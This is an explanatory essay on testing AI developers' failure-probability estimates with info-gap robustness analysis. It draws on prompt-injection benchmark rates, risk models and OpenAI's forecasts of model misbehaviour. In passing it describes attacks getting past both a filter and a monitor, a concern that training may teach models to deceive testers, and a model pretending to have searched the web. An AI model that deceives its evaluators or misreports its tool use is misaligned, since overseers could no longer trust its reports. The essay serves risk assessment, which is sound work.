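# Testing AI developers' failure-probability estimates when each estimate may be wrong by a bounded amount

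## What a published failure probability says and how it can be wrong

A failure probability is the chance that a specified failure happens in a specified unit of exposure, such as one task, one year or one deployment. Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish these figures, along with verbal judgements of how likely a failure is, when they release a model. They usually do so in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Developers use the figures and judgements to support a conclusion, for instance that the chance of a model helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack is low enough to allow its release.

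Every published failure probability is an estimate that somebody reached by measuring, calculating or guessing. The true probability stays unknown. How somebody made the estimate determines the ways it can be wrong.

### Three kinds of estimate

The simplest kind of published failure probability is a rate measured in tests. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted results for Claude Opus 5, a model from the developer Anthropic. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. These figures come from the same benchmark and differ tenfold because the unit of exposure changes from a single attempt to a series of fifteen,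 so a failure rate for Opus 5 means little without its unit. The figures apply to the attacks and settings in that benchmark, and they do not measure how often real attackers try or how much damage a successful attack does.

A risk model takes a quantity that nobody could measure as a whole and calculates it from its parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, each for a different type of cyberattack. Murray and Quarks work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and not at an AI developer. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The result is an expected loss in dollars, and the failure probability is one of its four factors. The unit of exposure is one year of one type of attack. The team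 assumed that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so a developer's safeguards do not reduce the estimated loss. They also counted only economic harm, although they note that an attack on critical infrastructure may kill people.

Expert judgement supplies estimates where neither tests nor records exist. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between those two. A typical question was how likely one step of an attack on a small company is to succeed, given that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker's AI can solve a benchmark task of a certain difficulty. The answer applies only to that step under those conditions, and it leaves out anything the expert did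 not think of.

Developers also state safety judgements in words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its model GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. That phrase has no probability or unit of exposure, so it could equally describe a fall in failures from 10% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

### Randomness, ignorance and four sources of error

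Suppose a model mishandles exactly 2% of the tasks of some kind. Whether it will mishandle the next one is random, and more testing won't make that predictable. But if nobody knows whether the rate is 2% or 6%, more testing does help. Risk analysts call this second kind of uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, epistemic uncertainty. A failure probability already expresses the randomness, and the possible error in an estimate of that probability is epistemic.

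Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers produce their systems by optimisation instead of assembling them from parts they understand.

The simplest source of error is too few trials. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 0% of 129 test scenarios. The following calculation is an illustration, not taken from any source, and assumes the scenarios were 129 independent trials. If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 27% chance that no attack succeeded. At a true rate of 2.3%, the chance would be about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence against a rate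 of 10% but weak evidence against a rate of 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new evaluation, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The same caution applies to that 0%, because it could mean zero failures in twenty trials or in twenty thousand.

Running more trials does not show how often a model will fail in conditions the test doesn't cover. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so a calculation that treats all attempts as alike understates the chance of an eventual breach. Touzet and colleagues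 give the example of a phishing detector, where the failure of the first 100 attacks helps attackers design the next one. Testers also sometimes set up a test wrongly. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised the values it had published for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, to correct a misconfiguration.

Mistaken judgement is harder to detect, because there is usually no true value to compare with. Murray and colleagues looked for indirect signs. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average ought to give a wide range, so they computed, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, which suggests that some experts had a much better sense of their own ignorance than others. One expert put a quantity at a third of its value without AI, apparently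 overlooking the baseline given on the page. The team also had language models make estimates as if they were experts. On one ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated far larger increases in total risk than the models did, in places more than ten times as large. Agreement would also have been weak evidence that the estimates were right, because, as the team point out, all the experts might be far from the truth.

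An estimate can also be wrong because it leaves out some ways to fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that a model covering only some scenarios may work as a lower bound on the total risk. Test results and expert guesses can be too high or too low, but omitting a path to harm can only push the estimate below the true risk. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer borrows a distinction from industrial practice between evident and hidden failures. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre, shows up in normal operation, while a hidden one, such as a flat spare, shows up only in an emergency when someone needs it. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may turn evident failures into hidden ones, because the training also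 rewards the model for deceiving the testers well.

### Combining probabilities

A barrier is any safeguard or condition that must fail before harm occurs. In an invented example, an AI system has two barriers, each tested on the same 1,000 harmful requests. A filter that screens requests misses 100, or 10%, and a monitor that checks answers misses 50, or 5%.

The joint failure probability is the chance that the filter and the monitor both miss the same request. If they are independent, meaning that the monitor is no more or less likely to miss a request when the filter has missed it, then the monitor misses 5% of the filter's 100 misses, which is 5 requests in 1,000, or 0.5%. But disguised wording that gets past the filter may tend to get past the monitor too. The joint failure probability then depends on a conditional probability, the chance that the monitor misses a request given that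 the filter has missed it. If that chance is 20%, both miss 20 requests, and the joint failure probability is 2%, four times the earlier figure. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this difference, because their individual miss rates would be the same as before.

When harm needs every barrier to fail, the rule is therefore to multiply, each time using the probability of a failure given all the failures before it:

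P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the filter failed)

Murray and colleagues apply the same rule to an attacker who must complete every step of an attack.

Other harms need only one failure. If a company keeps copies of a secret on two servers, a thief has to break into only one. If the break-ins are independent and have probabilities of 10% and 5%, the chance of losing the secret is 10% + 5% − 0.5% = 14.5%, where the subtraction removes the double counting of cases in which the thief breaks into both. Adding a server therefore raises the chance of harm, whereas adding a barrier in the first arrangement lowers it.

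Repeated attempts follow the second pattern, since an attacker with many tries needs only one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, ten would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99% (again an illustrative calculation, not Gray Swan's). The difference probably arises because some targets fail after a few attempts while others resist nearly all of them. Assuming independence overstates the risk here, whereas it understated the risk in the example of the filter and the monitor.

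### How far AI is from nuclear power and aviation

Engineers have combined failure probabilities this way for half a century, and they call the method probabilistic risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale. Fault trees work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while event trees work forwards from an initial mishap through the success or failure of each safety system.

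These industries use such estimates to decide which risks to accept. The former ExxonMobil engineer puts the highest annual risk that oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, though the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%. Assessors in these fields can usually draw on years or decades of records and detailed causal models, while AI developers, according to the engineer, have benchmarks.

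Lack of data is only part of the difficulty. An analyst can break an electricity grid down into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that nobody can do this with a modern neural network, because it does not divide into parts with known failure rates and may develop ways of failing that its designers did not foresee. Their method still traces paths from hazard to harm, but assessors place each likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of giving an exact probability. They also record the assumptions behind each choice.

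Jackson and colleagues add two more obstacles. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but AI risk models can't be checked this way because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption the workshop paper calls "rarely justified". For example, a system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection as well. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, since even ten inputs form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues handle this better than most, because their experts estimated each step given the step before it. Still, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that established risk methods have so far been applied comparatively little to the most advanced AI.

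*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that developers should publish a failure probability even if the number is a guess. The essay was published with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of the leading developers. It reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. None of them stated how much risk the developer would accept after all safeguards were in place, or set out a process for producing probabilities. Collman and colleagues' main objection is that these omissions imply that any risk a framework does not address is small enough to ignore, whereas critics can challenge a published number. They expect honest numbers to look terrible for the developers, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their argument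 does not depend on that expectation. Developers have changed their practices since then, and Anthropic, for example, published a Risk Report in August 2026.

The reservations come largely from people who build risk models themselves. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification because it lets decision-makers compare scenarios and see where a safeguard would help most, but they warn that readers give too much weight to figures that look precise. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues wrote up doubted that the available data justify more detailed models, which may give a false sense of accuracy. Murray and colleagues published their results in full but advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. Jackson and colleagues think a rough model may be good enough for ranking safeguards, since two models can give different estimates of a loss but the same answer about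 which safeguard reduces it most. Declaring a system safe enough requires better estimates, because one needs some idea of how bad things could be.

Neither side believes the present estimates are accurate, but an inaccurate estimate can still support a sound decision if correcting the error would not change the decision. Jackson and colleagues note that an error in a single input matters less when the final result hardly changes as that input varies widely. They also warn that in some models, small changes in assumptions overturn the result.

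Suppose that, in the filter and monitor example, the tolerated level (the highest overall failure probability the decision-maker accepts) is 1%. The system passes, because the calculation with independent barriers gave 0.5%. If the filter's miss rate stays at 10%, the system stops passing once the monitor misses more than 10% of what the filter lets through, compared with the estimated 5%. A modest test on unrepresentative requests could easily be wrong by that much, and the filter's 10% is also an estimate. The decision-maker therefore needs to know how wrong the inputs can be before the system no longer passes.

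## Info-gap analysis and its measure of robustness

Info-gap analysis is a way to calculate how large the errors in a set of estimates can become before a decision stops meeting its requirement. The mechanical engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, who originated the method, recommends it especially where probability distributions are unavailable or highly uncertain (*Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory*, 2026). He defines the gap in the name as the difference between what a decision-maker knows and what they could know (*Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps*, 2004).

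### The three parts of an analysis

Every info-gap analysis has a system model, a performance requirement and an uncertainty model. *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) introduces them with the example of a beam that must carry an uncertain load. The system model is the formula used to calculate the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam. The performance requirement is that the bending moment does not exceed the critical value, beyond which the beam fails. The uncertainty model describes how far the true load may differ from the engineer's estimate.

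In a test of a safety conclusion, the system model is the formula that combines the separate estimates into an overall failure probability. The requirement is that this probability not exceed the tolerated level.

The method is distinguished by its uncertainty model, which Ben-Haim calls an info-gap model. It is a family of sets, one for each value of a number h, called the horizon of uncertainty. In the simplest version, the set U(h) contains every combination of true values that is possible if no estimate is wrong by more than h. For a single estimate of 0.01, U(0.002) runs from 0.008 to 0.012, and U(0.005) runs from 0.005 to 0.015. Analysts can also scale the errors differently for different estimates.

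All info-gap models meet two conditions. At h = 0 there is no error, so U(0) contains only the estimates. Increasing h never removes a possibility, so U(0.005) contains everything in U(0.002).

The analyst therefore does not know h, and even someone who did would not know which member of U(h) is the true one. Ben-Haim assigns no probabilities to the members of a set, so the model gives no basis for calling a value at the edge of U(h) more or less likely than one in the middle.

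Robustness is the largest h at which even the worst member of U(h) meets the requirement. Write c for the tolerated level, and P(u) for the overall failure probability that the system model gives for a combination of values u. Then:

robustness at c = the largest h for which P(u) ≤ c for every u in U(h)

If the estimates themselves already give a failure probability above c, the robustness is zero.

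Suppose the beam has length L and carries a uniform load of estimated strength w, which may be wrong by up to h. The bending moment is then at most (w + h)L²/8. If the beam fails above a moment M, its robustness is 8M/L² − w, which is the difference between the uniform load that brings the beam to its limit and the estimated load.

In harder problems, most of the work is finding the worst case for a given h. The worst case never improves as h grows, because the set for each h contains the sets for all smaller values. An analyst can therefore calculate the worst case for many values of h, plot the results, and read off the h at which the worst case reaches the tolerated level.

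### Ben-Haim's two-unit example

*Probabilistic Reliability with Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2024) applies the method to two arrangements of a two-unit system. In the first, the system fails if either unit fails, like the pair of servers that each hold a copy of a secret. In the second, the system fails only if both units fail, like the filter and the monitor.

Let F1 and F2 be the failure probabilities of the two units, and F12 their joint failure probability. The overall failure probability is then:

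- F1 + F2 − F12, if either failure is enough
- F12, if both units must fail

Ben-Haim estimates F1 and F2 at 0.01 each and F12 at 0.0001, the same value F12 would have if the failures were independent. The estimated probability of overall failure is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199 if either unit's failure is enough, and 0.0001 if both units must fail.

His info-gap model allows each of the three estimates an error of up to h in either direction:

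|F1 − 0.01| ≤ h, |F2 − 0.01| ≤ h, |F12 − 0.0001| ≤ h

The model also excludes impossible combinations, in which a probability is negative, the chance that at least one unit fails exceeds 1, or a joint failure is more likely than the failure of either unit. Because F12 has its own error, the sets include cases in which the two units fail together more or less often than they would if their failures were independent.

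Suppose both units must fail. The worst case at horizon h is the highest joint failure probability in the set, which is 0.0001 + h. Setting this equal to the tolerated level c gives:

robustness = c − 0.0001

At a tolerated level of 0.001, the robustness is 0.0009, so the system would still pass if the true joint failure probability were ten times the estimate.

If either failure is enough, the worst case combines three errors. Both units fail as often as the set allows, at 0.01 + h each. They also fail together as rarely as the set allows, because two failures that coincide bring the system down only once. The lowest possible joint failure probability is 0.0001 − h, until it reaches zero at h = 0.0001 and can fall no further. The worst case is therefore:

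- (0.01 + h) + (0.01 + h) − (0.0001 − h) = 0.0199 + 3h, for h up to 0.0001
- (0.01 + h) + (0.01 + h) − 0 = 0.02 + 2h, for larger h

Ben-Haim plots this curve without solving it for h, but the algebra is short. Once h exceeds 0.0001, which happens at tolerated levels above 0.0202, setting 0.02 + 2h equal to c gives:

robustness = (c − 0.02)/2

When the tolerated level c is between 0.0199 and 0.0202, the robustness is (c − 0.0199)/3. At a tolerated level of 0.03, the robustness is 0.005, so each unit's failure probability could be 1.5% instead of 1% and the system would still pass.

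For the invented filter and monitor from earlier, the estimated joint failure probability was 0.5% and the tolerated level was 1%, so the robustness under Ben-Haim's model is 0.5 percentage points. If disguised wording raises the joint failure probability to 2%, the estimate is wrong by 1.5 percentage points, three times the error that the conclusion can withstand.

### Zero robustness and the price of more

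The following values come from the formulas above and illustrate how robustness depends on the tolerated level.

| Tolerated level | Robustness if both units must fail | Robustness if either failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| 0.0199 | 0.0198 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.0299 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.015 |

Each column has a zero at the system's estimated failure probability, which is 0.0001 if both units must fail and 0.0199 if either failure is enough. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing. If someone estimates a failure probability of 0.0199 and promises that it is no higher than 0.0199, the slightest underestimate breaks the promise. Ben-Haim and Cogan derive the same property for a mechanical system and state that it holds for all info-gap robustness functions.

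Zeroing matters to anyone who chooses between systems by comparing their estimated failure probabilities, because each system can be relied on to achieve its estimated figure only if the estimates behind it contain no error. Likewise, a developer's published estimate does not robustly support the claim that the true risk is at or below that estimate. It may support the weaker claim that the risk is below some higher level, and the robustness of that claim depends on how much higher the level is.

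In both columns, robustness increases only if the decision-maker accepts a higher failure probability. If both units must fail, each extra 0.01 in the tolerated level adds 0.01 to the robustness. If either failure is enough, it adds only 0.005, because the errors in both units count against the system. Ben-Haim labels a large slope a high "cost of robustness" on one slide, but on later slides he treats steeper curves as having a lower cost, which is consistent with these figures.

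Raising the tolerated failure probability can increase the measured robustness, but it does not make the system safer. A decision-maker who sets this level after seeing the robustness curve can choose one that gives the robustness they want, so the level must be based on a separate judgement about acceptable harm. If the robustness at that level is too small, the remaining options are to improve the system or to learn more about it.

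Ben-Haim's lecture notes give an example of improving a design this way. A town will release waste into a river and measure the density of biomass at several points downstream. An alarm goes off if any measurement exceeds a trigger value. The total biomass must be acceptably low whenever the alarm is silent, and the main uncertainty is how steeply the density may rise between two measuring points. Adding measuring points or lowering the trigger value makes the design more robust. The designer can therefore set the required robustness first, for instance that the design must still work if the estimated maximum slope is wrong by 50%, and then look for a combination of measuring points and trigger value that achieves it.

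Some decisions must meet several requirements. A developer might set one tolerated level for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. One way to combine the requirements, which Ben-Haim has used in project management, is to take the smallest of their robustness values as the overall robustness.

### When two options change places

An option's robustness curve starts at zero, where the tolerated level equals the option's own estimate, and rises as the tolerated level rises. The option with the better estimate is more robust at low tolerated levels, but if its curve rises more slowly, the other option can become more robust at higher ones. Ben-Haim calls this preference reversal.

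His example comes from the same lecture as the two units but concerns losses. One option has an estimated mean outcome of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The other has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so it does better on average but varies more. The requirement sets a limit on the loss that an option has only a small probability of exceeding. On these estimates, the first option is better because its bad outcomes are slightly less bad.

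Ben-Haim then lets the true distribution of outcomes differ from the estimated one, in particular by making extreme outcomes more common. Here h is a multiple of the size of a reference tail, and he explains that a robustness of 3 means the requirement is still met when the tail is three times that size. The reference tail is already heavy, with a probability of 0.1080 more than two standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.0228 for a normal distribution. The two robustness curves cross at h = 1. Beyond that point, the option with the mean of 0.05 is more robust, although it looked worse on the estimates.

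An invented example shows how the same thing can happen with failure probabilities. A developer can use a new monitor, with an estimated failure probability of 0.2%, or an old one, with an estimate of 0.4%. The new monitor has had less testing, so the developer allows for larger errors in its estimate. The worst-case failure probability is 0.2% + 0.3% × h for the new monitor and 0.4% + 0.1% × h for the old one. At a tolerated level of 0.45%, the new monitor has a robustness of about 0.8 and the old one 0.5. At 1%, the new monitor has a robustness of about 2.7 and the old one 6. The robustness curves cross at 0.5%, so a developer choosing by robustness should prefer the new monitor below that level and the old one above it.

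Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice between a promising but uncertain novelty and a familiar alternative an innovation dilemma. He concludes that info-gap theory "does not determine a unique 'rational decision'", because the ranking depends on the performance that the decision-maker demands. This is reasonable for a safety decision, since the new monitor may be the only one with any chance of meeting a very strict requirement, while the better-tested monitor can tolerate more error under a looser one.

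### Robustness is not a probability

A robustness of 0.005 means that the conclusion holds as long as no estimate is wrong by more than 0.005. It does not give the probability that the errors are that small, because an info-gap model does not contain a probability distribution of errors.

A more robust conclusion can therefore have a larger chance of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion about one system holds if an estimate from 100,000 representative trials is off by at most 0.005, and the conclusion about another system holds if one expert's guess is off by at most 0.01. The second conclusion has twice the robustness, but most people would trust the first more, because an error of 0.005 would be surprising after so many trials, while an expert's guess could easily be off by 0.01.

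*Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) presents a theorem with necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness to be equivalent to the probability of meeting a requirement. Where the conditions hold, a decision-maker who increases robustness also increases that probability, without having to know its value.

*Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) gives a simple example. Someone must choose between an existing technology, whose performance they know exactly, and a new one that looks better but is uncertain. Keeping the existing technology is certain to succeed if it meets the requirement and certain to fail if it doesn't, in which case switching cannot be worse. The decision-maker can therefore pick the option with the better chance of success without a probability distribution. Ben-Haim says that robustness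 tracks probability in many important situations, "though not invariably".

This result is of limited help with a developer's risk estimates. The simple case requires knowing one option's performance exactly, and nobody knows that about a frontier AI system. The general theorem, where it applies, only supports comparisons between options. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely it is to exceed the tolerated level, and a comparison showing that another model is more likely to exceed it doesn't answer that.

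Robustness also covers only the errors that the sets contain. Ben-Haim explicitly assumes that, for some value of h, the info-gap model includes a realistic description of the system. If the two-unit system had a third unit that the analyst had overlooked, and its failure alone could bring the system down, no value of h would account for it, because increasing h only widens the range of probabilities for failures already in the model.

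### Confidence intervals, sensitivity analysis and fixed bounds

A confidence interval also puts a range around an estimate, but its width comes from the data. The procedure for building a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples if the sampling assumptions hold. In an info-gap analysis, the width comes from the tolerated level and has no percentage attached.

The 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded illustrate the difference. If they were independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for the success rate would be about 2.3%. With a hundred times as many trials and still no success, the limit would fall to about 0.023%. If the tolerated level is 5%, the robustness of the 0% estimate is five percentage points in both cases, because robustness depends only on the estimate and the tolerated level. The extra trials matter only when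 someone judges whether an error of five points is plausible.

A confidence interval covers only the error from running too few trials, not the error from testing the wrong conditions. The horizon h limits the size of an error whatever its cause, so the same robustness figure applies to both kinds of error.

Ordinary sensitivity analysis comes closer to the info-gap method. Most commonly, an analyst changes one input, keeps the others at their estimates and observes how much the result moves. This can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. In the two-unit system that fails if either unit fails, the tolerated failure probability is 0.03. If only F1 is wrong, it can rise from 0.01 to 0.0201, an error of 0.0101, before the system exceeds that level. If all the estimates may be wrong at once, the system can tolerate errors of 0.005, about half as much.

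More elaborate sensitivity analyses vary several inputs together, and one could fairly call the info-gap method one of them. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), on a website devoted to criticism of the theory, points to a related measure, the radius of stability. Mathematicians and engineers had already used it for at least fifty years to find how far a value can move from its estimate before a system stops behaving acceptably. Critics add that such an analysis examines only values near the estimate, which is a serious objection if the estimate is badly wrong.

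In a worst-case analysis with a fixed bound, the analyst decides in advance how wrong the estimates can be and calculates the worst result within that bound. In Ben-Haim's words, the analyst is asking "how bad is the worst case?", whereas in an info-gap analysis the analyst calculates how wrong the models can be while the outcome stays acceptable. This amount is the robustness.

For a single system with a given tolerated level, the two methods always give the same verdict if they use the same sets. Suppose experts are sure no estimate in the two-unit system is wrong by more than 0.003. If either failure is enough, the worst case is 0.02 + 2 × 0.003 = 0.026, which is below the tolerated level of 0.03. The robustness is 0.005, which is larger than 0.003, so the system is acceptable by that measure too.

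The two criteria can favor different systems. With a fixed bound of h = 0.5, the new monitor in the earlier example has a worst case of 0.35% and the old one 0.45%, so an analyst who wants the smallest worst case picks the new monitor. At a tolerated level of 1%, an analyst who wants the greatest robustness picks the old one. Both monitors pass under the fixed bound, but the old one can withstand a larger error before its worst case exceeds 1%. If the experts are sure of their bound, that extra margin has no value and the new monitor is the better choice.

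A failure probability can't exceed 1, so some bound always exists. But a worst case in which every barrier is certain to fail would rule out every system, and Ben-Haim warns that worst cases this broad may be useless for decisions. A fixed bound helps only if the analyst has grounds for a tighter one, such as good records of how wrong similar estimates have been. Without such grounds, the analyst can still calculate that the two-unit system tolerates errors of 0.005. Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge whether an error of that size is large or small.

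## What kind of error to allow, and how much

In Ben-Haim's two-unit example, each of the three estimates may be wrong by the same absolute amount. An error of 0.0009 raises a unit's failure probability of 0.01 by 9%, but it makes the joint failure probability of 0.0001 ten times as large. An analyst has to decide whether to treat these as errors of equal size before asking how large an error is plausible.

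### Four scales of error

Let e be the estimate of a probability and p its true value. An analyst can limit the gap between them in at least four ways:

- Absolute error: |p − e| ≤ h
- Relative error: |p − e| ≤ h × e
- Multiplying factor: e/k ≤ p ≤ k × e, where k is at least 1
- Shift in log-odds: |ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(e/(1 − e))| ≤ h

The odds of a failure are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. To use a factor k in an info-gap model, the analyst sets h = ln k, so that h = 0 still means no error.

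The choice of scale can change which of two conclusions looks safer. In the following invented example, estimate A is a small probability well below its tolerated level, and estimate B is a larger probability close to its own tolerated level.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Tolerated level | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Largest tolerable absolute error | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Largest tolerable relative error | 900% | 25% |
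| Largest tolerable factor | 10 | 1.25 |
| Largest tolerable shift in log-odds | 2.31 | 0.29 |

B is more than five times as robust as A when error is measured in absolute terms, but A is far more robust on the other three scales. A's conclusion holds even if the true value is ten times the estimate, while B's fails once the true value is more than 25% above the estimate.

### Which scale suits rare failures

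For rare failures, it is usually better to limit the error by a factor than by an absolute amount, because many causes of error multiply the measured failure rate. Suppose only disguised requests make a model fail, and a test contains half as many of them as real use does. The true failure rate is then twice the measured one, whether the measured rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A grader that overlooks half of all failures has the same effect. A single absolute limit doesn't suit such errors when estimates vary widely in size. An allowance of 0.005 is modest for an estimate of 0.2, but for an estimate of 0.00001 it lets the true rate be about 500 times the estimate.

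Absolute errors determine how much extra harm people suffer. If B's true value is 0.25, there are 50 more failures in every 1,000 uses than the estimate implied, whereas a tenfold error in A adds only nine. But the tolerated level already reflects how much harm is acceptable, so the remaining question is how easily an error could carry the true value past that level. For a rare failure, the factor is a better guide to that than the absolute error.

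Relative error and the multiplying factor are interchangeable for underestimates, since a true value 900% above the estimate is ten times the estimate. They differ for overestimates, because a relative error of only 100% allows the true value to be zero, while a factor of 10 allows it to be no lower than a tenth of the estimate.

When probabilities are small, log-odds give almost the same answer as a factor, because the odds are nearly equal to the probability. A's margin of 2.31, for example, is close to the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30. The answers differ more as probabilities grow. Multiplying 0.2 by 10 gives an impossible probability of 2, but multiplying its odds by 10 gives a probability of 0.71. The size of a shift in log-odds is also the same whether it is measured on failures or successes. If B's failure probability rises from 0.2 to 0.25, its success probability falls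 from 0.8 to 0.75. The log-odds shift by 0.29 in both cases, but the factor is 1.25 for failure and only 1.07 for success. A factor is easier to explain and works well if every estimate is small. Log-odds are safer if a calculation mixes rare failures with likely ones, such as a 20% chance that a monitor misses what a filter has missed.

Neither scale works for an estimate of exactly zero, because zero times any factor is still zero. No prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, and an analyst who entered that result as 0% would be allowing no error. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of successful attacks and 1 to the number of scenarios, which gives 0.5/130, or about 0.4%. The analyst could instead use an upper limit on the failure probability.

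### What a run without failures can establish

If every trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.00299. If the true rate were higher, the tester would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same calculation at OpenAI. They note that a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled conversations. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

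The limit holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose a tenth of real requests are of a kind the 1,000 trials left out, and the model fails on 5% of those. These failures alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.5%, above the supposed limit of 0.3%.

Two other assumptions can fail without anyone changing the conditions. If the 1,000 trials are really 100 different requests, each reworded ten times, and the rewordings always succeed or fail together, the tester has 100 independent trials and the limit is about 3%. And if the grader notices only half of the failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of 0.6%. (All of these figures are illustrations.)

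When failures do occur, a similar calculation shows how much of a margin chance alone could use up. Suppose A and B each come from 1,000 independent trials, with one failure for A and 200 for B. The 95% upper limits are about 0.0047 and 0.22. Both are below the tolerated levels, so both conclusions still hold after allowing for chance. But this leaves room for a further factor of about 2.1 from all other causes for A, and only about 1.13 for B. Statistical calculations can't show whether the other causes produce errors that large. To judge that, an analyst needs examples of estimates that somebody later checked.

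### How far OpenAI's forecasts missed

The best such comparison for AI models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. The forecast for each kind was the proportion of replies that contained it. After the release, they used the same grader to check replies from real use and compared the results with the forecasts.

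The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Their main test was on GPT-5.4, and they also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They first registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced the revised forecasts, although the team did not make them entirely before release.

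Most of the forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and describes the errors in the tail as roughly ten times larger. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

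The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Dividing the published rates for GPT-5.4 by the forecasts shows that 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two, and the other five were all too low. The largest overestimate, for self-harm, was by a factor of about 1.5. This calculation is for illustration, and the team do not present it. For the retrospective forecasts for the two earlier models, the team published rates for nine kinds of disallowed content, and again every miss of more than a factor of two was an underestimate. Allowing equal factors upwards and downwards would ignore this pattern. An info-gap model doesn't have to be symmetrical, and for a safety conclusion about a single failure rate, only the upward allowance matters.

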